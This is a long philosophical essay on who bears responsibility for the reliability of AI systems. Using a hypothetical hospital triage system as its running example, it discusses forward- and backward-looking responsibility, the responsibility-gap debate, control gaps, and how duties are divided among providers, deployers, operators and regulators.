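# Responsibility for the reliability of AI systems: prevention, control, trust and blame

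## Responsibility before harm and blame after it

Responsibility for the reliability of an AI system is the obligation of those who build, supply or use it to make sure it works dependably for the people its failures could hurt. This obligation is strongest in high-stakes deployment, where a failure can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or some other grave harm that is hard to reverse. It exists before anything goes wrong. After a failure, there are further questions about who has to explain it, who has to pay for it, and whether anyone deserves blame. The word "responsibility" covers all of this, so its meanings are easy to confuse.

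In a hypothetical example, a hospital's emergency department receives 50,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have a dangerous condition. Doctors working without AI recognise the condition in 900 of these patients and miss it in 100. The hospital introduces an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees at once and which go to the waiting room, hoping to miss fewer than 100.

What the hospital must do before the system sorts any patients and who is answerable if a patient dies in the waiting room because the system put him there are separate questions that need separate answers.

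### Two senses of the word

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word became established in modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that would be responsible to the people. Twentieth-century philosophers mostly asked whether anyone is truly the author of their own acts if the laws of nature fix everything in advance, and this question made blame central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* keeps to this tradition. It sets obligations aside and covers only whether a person stands in the right relation to their actions for others to hold them accountable. Much of the philosophical writing is therefore about blame after harm, and rather little of it is about earlier decisions, such as whether to install an AI system.

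Prospective responsibility is the obligation to see to it that something happens or does not happen. Some authors call it forward-looking or active responsibility. Retrospective, or backward-looking, responsibility concerns something that has already happened, and a person bears it when others can properly hold them responsible for the event. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel has put both into formulas:

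- A is forward-looking responsible for X to B when A owes it to B to see to it that X.
- A is backward-looking responsible for X to B when it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X.

Here A is the hospital, B is each patient who arrives, and X is that the dangerous cases reach a doctor in time. It is useful to include B because what the hospital owes to different patients can conflict. For example, it also owes something to the patient with a broken wrist, who will wait longer if the system sends too many people to the front of the queue. In the formula for backward-looking responsibility, the most important word is "fitting". A family may never complain, or may complain without grounds, and neither fact settles whether the hospital is responsible.

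The two senses of responsibility differ in the point in time from which we judge, which van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, distinguish from grammatical tense. We can ask today whether the hospital had a forward-looking responsibility last March, but we have to answer from the standpoint of last March, without taking the patient's later death into account. An inquiry that starts from the death will nearly always find some step that would have saved him. Whether the hospital was obliged to take that step depends on what it could know and do at the time.

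These two senses of responsibility are connected. A captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, so after a shipwreck people hold the captain responsible, usually because they think more care might have prevented it. The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also points out that, as a result, people who disagree about what someone ought to have done will also disagree about whether to blame them. This often happens in disputes about AI.

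### Blame, answerability and liability

Suppose the patient has died. To call someone blameworthy for the death is to call them a fitting target of blame, whether or not anyone goes on to blame them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give three conditions that philosophers widely accept, while arguing about the details:

- The person is a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and to act on them.
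- The person had causal control, which means that they performed the action or caused the consequence.
- The person knew that the action was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences, or should have known it.

Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Blaming them seems misplaced, even though they caused the explosion. A nurse who follows an AI system's ranking is in much the same position if nothing on the screen or in the patient's face gives her reason to doubt it.

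The control condition is harder to specify when several people contribute, as they nearly always do with an AI system. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, each unaware of the others, pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. None of the three could have saved the lake by holding back, since the other two doses would still have poisoned it, but it seems wrong to excuse them all. Van de Poel and Sand tentatively propose requiring only that the person's act would have made the difference in some possible scenario. They concede that this requirement may be too weak. It still rules out the defence that the harm would have happened anyway, which the supplier, the manager who bought the system and the doctor who ignored an alarm might otherwise each offer.

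Veluwenkamp and Hindriks sort the defences a person may have for an apparent wrong into justifications, excuses and exemptions. A person has a justification when a stronger obligation overrode the one they broke, for example if they promised to help a friend move house but their mother needed urgent care. An excuse is a fact about the situation, such as coercion, sudden dizziness, or ignorance that was not the person's own fault. An exemption depends on what the agent is like. Young children lack enough moral control to be blamed, and on the usual view so do psychopaths. Philosophers typically deny moral agency to autonomous machines as well, so the hospital cannot pass the blame to its software.

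People can be blamed for harm they could not control at the time if they had control earlier. A drunk person, for example, may have no control at the moment of an accident, but could have stopped drinking while still sober. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. In the hospital, it may well be more common than direct blame, because the staff on duty that night could perhaps do nothing, while a manager who had skipped the tests three months before could have done a lot.

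Answerability means owing others an explanation and justification of what happened, and it requires less than blame does. Van de Poel and Sand, who call it accountability, argue that a reasonable suspicion of control is enough to create it. If someone slaps you in the middle of a conversation, you may ask why. If a seizure moved their arm, they are not to blame, but your question was still proper. Similarly, the dead patient's family may ask how the system ranked him, what tests it had passed and who approved it, without first proving a fault.

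Liability means owing compensation or repair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. He could have avoided the risk only by never entering the shop, yet most people think he should make some amends, because otherwise the shopkeeper bears the whole loss. Van de Poel and Sand cite H. L. A. Hart for the view that moral liability presupposes blameworthiness, and Tony Honoré for the view that causing the harm can sometimes be enough. The vase case seems to favour Honoré, since the customer can pay without admitting fault. If Honoré is right, the hospital could owe the family money even though nobody in it did wrong.

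### What it takes to see to it

A hospital that is responsible for seeing that dangerous cases reach a doctor in time is free to choose its means, such as better software, more nurses, or no software at all. In *Responsibilities*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) distinguishes responsibilities of this sort, which dictate results, from duties, which dictate actions. A rule that a nurse must take every patient's blood pressure is a duty in his sense.

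That freedom could make the responsibility look empty until the results come in. Goodin's account of what "seeing to it that X" involves prevents this. He sets three minimum requirements, which van de Poel and Sand quote in full. The responsible person must:

1. satisfy themselves that some process is in place that will bring X about;
2. check from time to time that the process is still running and performing as expected;
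3. alter or replace the process when it no longer seems likely to bring X about.

To satisfy itself, the hospital needs evidence beyond a supplier's brochure that the system picks out dangerous cases among patients like its own. It also has to look beyond the software, because a correct ranking doesn't help patients if no doctor is free to see them. It has to keep checking because the process can get worse even if nobody changes the software. The mix of patients may change, the reception desk may change its form, or nurses who used to take a second look may stop doing so. The hospital can alter or replace the process only if somebody has the authority to withdraw the system and the department still knows how to work without it.

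These requirements do not include X actually occurring. Goodin also writes, "It is not enough that X occurs." So a person can meet the responsibility even if harm happens, and can breach it even if none does.

Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a public transport company's director, who must see to it that passengers travel safely. She hires qualified drivers, has them instructed to drive safely, buys safe vehicles and arranges regular inspection and maintenance. If a storm or a terrorist attack still injures passengers, she has fully met her responsibility, and the injuries do not show that assigning it to her was a mistake.

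The hospital can be in breach even if no patient is harmed. Suppose it installs the system on a salesman's word, asks nobody to check the results and makes no plan for withdrawing it. For a year, by luck, every dangerous case reaches a doctor in time. The patients got the outcome the hospital owed them, but the hospital did nothing to ensure it. It was in breach from the first day, and an inspector could have established that then.

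It is fair to assign such a demanding responsibility only to someone who can fulfil it. Van de Poel and Sand propose, as a first approximation, that the person must know at least one feasible process leading to X, and must be able to monitor it and intervene so as to ensure X under normal circumstances. They do not require success in all circumstances, so the director need not be able to prevent storms. The requirement therefore depends on what counts as normal. A terrorist attack on a bus plainly does not. A patient with unusual symptoms is harder to exclude, because emergency departments see such patients every day, and a hospital that treated each of them as unforeseeable would be excusing itself too easily.

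### Reliability, reliance, trust and control

The hospital has to make sure the system is reliable, meaning that it dependably does what is required of it under stated conditions and over a stated period. That requirement has to be set before anyone can judge reliability. A system that marked all 50,000 patients as urgent would miss none of the 1,000 dangerous cases, but it would be useless because everyone would be back in one queue. Designers of real systems face the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias discussed a program for finding lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its makers had made it very unlikely to pass a sick patient as healthy but had taken much less precaution against false alarms, so whether it is reliable depends on which kind of mistake is being considered.

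Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work. A nurse can rely on an unreliable system for months, so a user's reliance does not show that the system deserves it. Trust is reliance that accepts vulnerability to another and, on many accounts, also expects commitment or good will from them. A patient who sits in the waiting room because the hospital told him he could wait is trusting the hospital in this sense, and probably does not know there is any software to rely on.

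Control over outcomes is the ability to change a system's results in response to reasons before harm occurs. An annual list of missed patients gives no control over what happened to those patients, though it may help with next year's. A stop button gives little control if nobody learns when to press it. The condition about reasons has roots in the work of the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which van de Poel and Sand draw. Fischer and Ravizza require that a person's action come from a process of their own that responds to reasons, and that the outcome respond to the action, but not that the person be able to bring about any result they like. Meaningful human control is more demanding because it also requires someone who understands the system to take responsibility for its conduct.

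### The responsibility gap

Matthias observes that with ordinary machines, control passes from maker to operator through the manual. An operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for what the machine does, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement, because its maker can no longer predict its behaviour and its operator cannot control it. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He does not think good statistics help, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors and so does not establish who is responsible for one. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out each candidate for blame when an autonomous weapon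 deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have disclosed the risk, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns. The commanding officer did not control the choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but understand too little about morality to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that it is wrong to send the weapons to war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. A similar case in the hospital would be a patient who dies after a system that had passed sound tests produces a ranking that no one chose or could have foreseen. A responsibility gap is a case of this kind, in which blame for harm by an artificial agent seems fitting but no human is a proper target for it.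 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are any such gaps, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) presents the concept itself as defective.

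## Whether a duty to prevent harm needs someone to blame

Nearly everyone who writes about responsibility gaps agrees that people should prevent AI systems from causing harm. They disagree about what happens to that duty when a system injures someone and no human deserves the blame. Some philosophers think nobody should use such a system. Others deny that the situation ever arises, or think that having someone to blame is not an injured person's main claim.

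### The case for not using the system

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, restate Matthias's worry about learning machines as a dilemma. A society must either stop holding people culpable for what learning systems do or give up the systems. Sparrow takes the second option for autonomous weapons. Matthias thought we cannot give up learning systems, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

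The argument that nobody should use the system because nobody would be to blame assumes that it is wrong to expose people to a danger for which no one would be culpable. But some of the 100 patients whom the hypothetical hospital's doctors miss each year presumably had symptoms that would have misled any competent doctor, so the hospital already has deaths for which nobody is to blame. If an AI system could bring the number below 100, refusing it because nobody would be to blame for some of the remaining deaths would let more patients die, and some deaths would still be nobody's fault.

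Simpson and Müller similarly reply that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They argue that the same can hold for AI, provided that society reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and tolerates only the failures that the technology makes unavoidable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think this reply comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers disagree about what it means for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who doubts that the law's usual assumptions about foreseeability fit systems with emergent behaviour.

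This objection is fair, but it concerns the lack of a standard of care, and having someone to blame would not provide one. A hospital that cannot say how much care would be enough has a good reason to wait, even if a manager has already volunteered to take the blame.

Christian List proposes a milder rule, under which society would permit autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if it can hold them, or at least their legal representatives, responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that nobody doubts the moral agency of legal representatives, so this condition is easy to meet. Meeting it does not address the lack of control that made the machine dangerous.

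### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. Their argument has six steps:

1. An artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human for it.
3. Where blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. Where there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
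5. So wherever blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So steps 1 and 2 are never true together.

Steps 1 and 2 are the definition of a responsibility gap. Step 3 follows from how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". The argument depends mostly on step 4, which they take from "reason implies can", the general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. The philosopher Bart Streumer has defended this principle. On this principle, nobody has a reason to go back in time and warn the triage nurse, however useful that would be.

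One weakness is that step 2 excludes only humans. If the artificial agent could bear the blame itself, steps 1 and 2 could both be true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this possibility for collective agents, such as companies and universities, which many philosophers regard as moral agents. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the agent is not a proper target for blame. This premise is easy to accept for triage software but less obvious for the hospital, which is also a collective agent.

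The ambiguity of "possible" causes more trouble. In one sense it is always possible to blame someone. The dead patient's family could blame the receptionist, for example. So step 2 has to mean that no human is a *proper* target. But "reason implies can" is about what people are able to do. If "possible" means "within someone's ability" in steps 4 and 5, then step 5 is compatible with there being no proper target. If it means "proper" throughout, then step 4 no longer follows from Streumer's principle. Step 4 might still be true, but it is then very close to the claim that there are no gaps, and someone who believes in gaps has no reason to accept it.

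A believer in gaps can also reject step 3 by using a weaker notion than fitting blame. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote, describes a gap as a case in which a machine without moral agency does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. None of these conditions implies that blame is fitting, so they do not contradict one another. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that measuring machines against adult humans is an anthropomorphic mistake. Young children lack moral agency too, and when one causes harm we do not think that any blame is missing. That seems right about the child, but if a hospital put a four-year-old in charge of triage, people would ask who had put him there. The comparison directs attention to the people who installed the system, and does not show that nobody is responsible.

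"Reason implies can" is also open to some doubt. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason "does not evaporate" when it is too late to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The original reason seems to remain even though the parent can no longer act on it. A defender of the principle can reply that the parent's remaining reason is to do something still possible. The trip was also possible once, whereas in a responsibility gap there was never a proper target for blame. So Gardner's observation does not refute step 4. It is more useful as a suggestion that the hospital might owe a family the next best thing when nobody is to blame.

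The incoherence argument therefore rules out responsibility gaps only if one accepts Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's demanding sense of "fitting" and their reading of "possible". Even someone who accepts both would not know, in a particular case, whether blame was inappropriate or someone was to blame after all.

### Blameless harm and indirect blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people see gaps because they overlook one of these two possibilities. Their "no-blame point" is that an outcome can be terrible, or an action wrong, without anyone deserving blame. They imagine a sober driver who has an accident because the sun shines in her eyes. If she was neither negligent nor reckless, the accident is tragic but she is not to blame.

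Blame may belong to an earlier failure, as with the drunk driver, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that the person who failed need not be the one who directly caused the harm. If you sabotage a car and its owner crashes, you may well be to blame for the crash. They apply this to AI by distinguishing operators, who direct or supervise a system in use, from enablers, who design, make, supply or regulate it. In their example, the safety officers and managers of an industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a mechanical failure injures a worker. The operators on duty have an excuse, since the measures were not their job, but the safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. A fully self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may have been negligent. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also count manufacturers and regulators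 among those who may be indirectly to blame.

They use the same point to answer the fear that companies could use their machines to avoid blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit has warned that responsibility gaps would create a loophole for people who want to escape blame, and a report for the Council of Europe expressed a similar worry about large technology companies. But someone who deliberately sets up a machine to do wrong in order to avoid blame is to blame for setting it up. This settles the deliberate cases, but carelessness is more common, and it is harder to deal with because it often consists of small lapses by many people.

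Suppose the supplier's instructions were a little vague, the manager ran a trial for two weeks when four would have been better, and the nurses had gradually stopped taking a second look. Each lapse was minor, but together they caused a patient's death. Everyone fell somewhat short, so it would be odd to call the death a pure accident, but it would be harsh to blame any one of them for all of it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention that one could define gaps by degree, so that a gap exists when people can attribute too little blame for the severity of the event. They do not pursue the idea, but it fits this case better than their all-or-nothing definition.

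The philosopher David Copp considers cases in which every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent that can bear the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that some organisations may respond only to self-interest. Such an organisation would be exempt from blame, as a young child is, however strongly people felt that someone must be to blame. If they are right, whether anyone can properly blame the hospital depends on how it makes decisions. If a nurse's warning that the system is endangering patients can get it switched off, the hospital has at least some capacity to respond to moral reasons. This is much less clear if only the threat of a lawsuit can get it switched off.

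### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem with artificial agents is a lack of control. They define an agent as having a control gap exactly when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. On the usual view, software can at best imitate this ability. A triage system doesn't need to understand why it matters that an elderly man is playing down his chest pain, but it has to rank him as if it did. Humans can have control gaps too. A drunk driver has one from the moment he gets into his car, whether or not he hits anyone.

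Control gaps expose other people to excessive risk and tend to lead to accidents for which someone is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer that it is wrong to leave these gaps open, and that there is a duty of moral control, which requires avoiding or closing them. They describe it as a second-order duty to make sure that an agent is in a position to meet its other obligations. For software, this duty falls on the enablers. Designers and manufacturers are responsible for how the system works, and regulators for whether and where people may use it. They can close a gap by improving the system, giving its human operators real control over it, adding safeguards, or restricting its use.

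A control gap can exist for years without causing an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the enablers are directly to blame for the gap throughout, and indirectly to blame for any harm that later results. Blame therefore remains important in their account, but it attaches mainly to the failure to prevent harm.

They also assume that a control gap in an artificial agent is always due to some failure by its enablers, which seems too strong. Suppose a new infection reaches the hospital's district overnight, and the system ranks its early symptoms as harmless. The system is now dangerous, although nobody has yet failed at anything. The hospital still has a duty to prevent harm by closing the gap as soon as it can discover it, even though nobody is to blame for the danger.

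Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that an agent has a control gap, meaning too little control, if and only if the risks it poses to others are morally unacceptable. The acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent and may well be lower for machines than for people, so they reject the suggestion that a machine is good enough once it makes fewer mistakes than humans.

A risk can be unacceptable even when nobody lacks moral control, because moral control is an ability and people can have an ability without using it. A sober and skilful driver who races past a school for fun has all the control she needs, but she poses an unacceptable risk. Similarly, a triage system could respond to every medically relevant reason while the hospital's managers, to save money, employed so few doctors that urgent patients still waited for hours. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks might say that the control gap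 is then in the hospital. But if the managers understand the danger and accept it, they don't lack that ability either.

There are also systems with little control that pose little risk, such as a crude triage program in a department where an experienced nurse examines everyone the program sends to the waiting room. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can account for this case because they think safeguards reduce the control a system needs. But then the control a system "ought to have" is whatever amount keeps the risk acceptable, so the definition adds little to the demand for acceptable risk. An inspector would do better to ask about control and risk separately. If control is poor, the hospital should change the system or its supervision, whereas high risk despite good control may mean it needs more doctors.

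### Four gaps, only one of them about blame

So far the responsibility gap has been a gap in blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this is only one of four gaps that AI can create or widen:

- A *culpability gap* arises when people contribute to a wrong but all have legitimate excuses, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people become less able to explain their reasons and actions to one another. An example is a doctor who cannot tell her patient how an AI system arrived at the diagnosis she is giving him.
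- A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision made by a public body. AI can cause this by moving discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who design, control or use a system are not sufficiently aware of their obligations to those it affects, or lack the ability or the motivation to meet them.

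Even if the incoherence argument succeeds, it removes only the culpability gap. The other gaps have their own causes, many of them unrelated to machine learning. Companies keep their systems secret to protect them from competitors. Large bureaucracies have long made it difficult to say who did what, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who were unable or unwilling to explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

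The active responsibility gap matters most for preventing harm, and it takes two forms. In the first, people don't recognise their obligation to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harmful effects is not her job. In the second, people know their obligation but cannot meet it, as with soldiers who understand international law but have too little training with a new AI weapon, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors to misuse it. A hospital manager who assumes that safety is entirely the supplier's job makes the same mistake as the IT manager. If a patient dies, she may well be blameworthy, because she should have known better. So the hospital could have someone to blame and still have nobody preventing harm.

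In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others: the epistemic responsibility gap, which is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and control misalignment, which is a problem with how control is distributed. His earlier paper with Hindriks had set difficulties of identification aside, on the ground that the responsibility gap was meant to capture something deeper.

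The revised concept is more useful to a hospital than the old one. Suppose the supplier updates the system every week and keeps no record of which version ranked the patient who died. Somebody may have made a culpable mistake in one of the updates, but nobody will ever find out who. This situation is coherent, and the hospital could have prevented it by insisting on proper records when it signed the contract.

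### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that after an AI system causes harm, there are normally too many responsible people, rather than too few, as is usually feared. By responsibility he means answerability, and he gives a sufficient condition for it. A person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prospective obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this answerability strict because it does not depend on fault.

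Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Like every driver, he had an obligation to guard against accidents, and he caused one. Kiener holds that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not control what happened. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and this driver has nothing to reconsider. Kiener replies that a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect the family. He presents strict answerability as the best explanation of why such a driver still owes something, but does not claim to have proved it.

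Many people can meet this condition when an AI system fails. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, since one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else is also responsible. The size of a person's contribution can affect how strongly they are obliged to answer, but not whether they are answerable. The same reasoning applies to testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators.

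Kiener recognises that this abundance creates a problem, because demanding an answer from everyone is impractical and singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could voluntarily take responsibility, which would allow others to hold that person answerable without injustice.

The difficulty may be smaller than Kiener fears. Giving an explanation is much less of a burden than being punished, so it is less unjust to ask one person for an explanation first. Kiener also says that it can be appropriate to begin with those who bear more responsibility. The hospital could also decide in advance which doctor or manager will speak to families and get answers from everyone else.

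Kiener has shown that we can ask many people to answer for harm, but the pessimists worried that we would have nobody to blame for it. He replies that anyone who still sees a gap has to explain why we need blame once people reliably answer for the harm they cause.

### Duties come before blame

Kiener's condition makes answerability after a harm depend on an obligation that existed before it. The philosopher Antony Duff defends the general principle that retrospective responsibility depends on prospective responsibility, which also determines its scope. We ask the driver, rather than other people, about the accident because he was responsible for guarding against accidents.

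Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply Duff's principle to AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. She specifies in advance its rules and priorities and when it must refer back to her. Later she inspects what it has done and revises her instructions. Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or declines so many meetings that one of her students no longer gets any supervision. Baum and colleagues ask whether her instructions protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised them often enough for the risks involved. These questions can be answered even when nobody could have foreseen the particular message. If we asked instead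 whether she foresaw or controlled that message, the answer would nearly always be no, and there would seem to be a responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues distinguish several outcomes. If she did everything well and harm occurred anyway, she owes an explanation but deserves no blame. If she was negligent, she may be blameworthy. If her instructions were sound and the system failed to follow them, the provider has to answer. A single harm may make both her and the provider fully answerable, and they regard deciding whom to approach first as a manageable governance problem.

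If Duff's principle is correct, a duty to prevent harm cannot depend on there being someone to blame, because we have to know what people owed before we can judge whether they are blameworthy. The pessimists start from the harm, look for someone who controlled it, find nobody and conclude that nobody is responsible. On Duff's view, they should start by asking what people owed.

But the principle helps only if someone already had the relevant duty. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps* that some writers try to avoid gaps in the case of autonomous weapons by holding military commanders responsible, but that other AI cases involve nobody with a comparable role. If no one at the hospital has the job of checking the system's results at weekends, no one will have to answer for failing to check them, except perhaps whoever was supposed to assign the job. Baum and colleagues also limit their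 account to a single person in charge and say that extending it to institutions would take further work. Applying their reasoning to a hospital, an institution with a board, several departments and an outside supplier, is plausible but goes beyond what they have argued.

They agree with the pessimists about some systems. They hold that people should postpone using a system that nobody can oversee properly, and they believe that current AI agents mostly fall short of the requirements in their account of oversight. They favour postponement because nobody could meet the duty to guard against harm, not because, as the pessimists argue, nobody could be blamed afterwards.

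### What blame adds

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer the most substantial answer to Kiener's question of what purpose blame still serves. They begin with deterrence, arguing that the more easily people can legitimately escape blame, the less incentive they have to aim for a high level of safety. A supplier who expects every failure to count as nobody's fault may well test less.

But people who escape blame for a death can still deserve blame for neglecting their duty, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold about enablers who leave a control gap open. Blame for neglect is probably the better incentive, since people can be blamed before a patient dies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves think that having to explain one's actions makes people more careful. Which of these pressures works best is an empirical question, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim only that the incentives would "arguably"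 weaken.

They also argue that victims of unjust harm would be less likely to receive compensation, which can be symbolic as well as financial. Financial compensation is the easier part, because liability can exist without fault, although Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay. Symbolic compensation depends on what happened. If nobody did anything wrong, a public condemnation would be false, and the family has no claim to one. If a manager knowingly skipped the tests, a detailed explanation of how she did it would not be enough, and the family could reasonably expect the hospital to admit that skipping them was wrong. Kiener accepts this, since he thinks that blame may be warranted once an inquiry has uncovered fault. The family therefore has a claim to an honest inquiry that could end in blame, but cannot demand that outcome in advance.

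Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's last argument concerns respect. Blame expresses the resentment of people who have been wronged, and it reaffirms the norms that the wrongdoer broke. They fear that if there is never a legitimate target for blame, people may become helpless and sceptical about all moral judgement, or may look for a scapegoat. Kiener would reply that the lorry driver shows respect by answering the parents, and that no one needs to blame him for the accident.

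This reply is convincing as long as the driver cooperates. If he shrugs and walks away, we can blame him for his disregard, as Kiener accepts, quoting the philosopher Adam Piovarchy. We could likewise blame a supplier that refused to explain to a family how its system had ranked the patient, and if nobody could blame it for refusing, it would have little reason to cooperate. A duty to prevent harm can therefore exist even when nobody is to blame for a particular death, but it would be hard to sustain if people couldn't be blamed for neglecting it or refusing to account for it.

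## Deciding who owes what

A duty to make an AI system reliable protects people only once it is assigned to particular parties. If a hospital and its AI supplier each expect the other to check the system's results, a fault can go unnoticed for months, even though both mean well. Four parties have to share the duty: the provider, which develops and supplies the system; the deployer, which puts it to use; the operators, who work with it daily; and the regulator, which decides whether and where others may use it.

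### Duty should follow control

The distinction between enablers and operators is a useful start. The provider and the regulator are enablers, and so are the hospital's managers, who choose the system, the rules for overruling it and the staffing. The triage nurses are operators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that one employee can have both kinds of task. A senior nurse may sort patients in the morning as an operator and write the department's rules in the afternoon as an enabler, and she owes different things in each role.

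The obvious rule is that each party should take care of what it controls, because the others can't. Only the provider can retrain the model, only the managers can put another nurse on the night shift, and only the nurse at the desk can notice that a patient has turned grey.

Taken literally, though, the rule rewards people for having little control. A hospital could shrink its duties by signing a contract that gives it no test results, no records and no say over updates. A party's duties should therefore depend on the control it could reasonably have obtained, as well as the control it has. The hospital could have asked for better terms or refused to sign. It has a duty to put itself in a position to meet its obligations, so if it cannot get the means to check a triage system, it should not use that system for triage. It may pay a laboratory to do the testing, but it still owes its patients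 some assurance that the testing took place.

### Control should follow duty

Whoever receives a duty must also receive the control, information and time to meet it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) propose four tests for whether an organisation has assigned a duty properly. The duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is having to take over a self-driving car instantly, and their example of a conflict is an engineer who must both deliver a product on time and make it safe.

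Suppose the hypothetical hospital tells its triage nurses to "review the system's decisions". The instruction is unclear because "review" is undefined. It may also be unachievable. The hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, or about 137 a day, so spending five minutes on each ranking would take more than eleven hours of nursing time daily. If the nurses must also keep the queue moving, the two duties conflict. A manager who issues this instruction assigns a duty without giving the nurses the means to fulfil it.

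Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, say that a person who must approve an AI agent's actions needs three things. She needs to know why the agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. She needs enough time to consider this before the action happens. She also needs the authority to refuse, enforced by the system's design because an agent can ignore a policy document. They think most current arrangements provide none of these, though they offer no survey as evidence. Whether supervisors who have all three can intervene in practice is a separate empirical question.

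When managers break the converse rule, operators usually have an excuse, as they did at the industrial plant whose managers neglected crucial safety measures. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest treating a pattern of blameless operators and blameworthy enablers as a sign, though not proof, that the organisation has a control gap.

### Many hands and the nearest person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in 1980, with large organisations in mind. AI development adds more contributors. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of unknown staff in different clinics who recorded training data over many years, and the many programmers who wrote free software tools without medical use in mind.

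Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three people each add a dose of poison to a lake, and any two doses are enough to poison it. The test correctly counts all three people as causes, because each dose is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. By the same reasoning, though, it would count a great many people as causes of a death in a waiting room, and it cannot determine which of them should have been guarding against that death.

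Ryan and colleagues report that Thompson's own remedy is to create bodies with a specific duty of oversight and to give conflicting responsibilities to different people. In the hospital, the manager whose budget depends on keeping the system should not be the person who reports on whether it is safe.

Without a division of responsibility, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. This protects the reputation of the technology rather than the person operating it.

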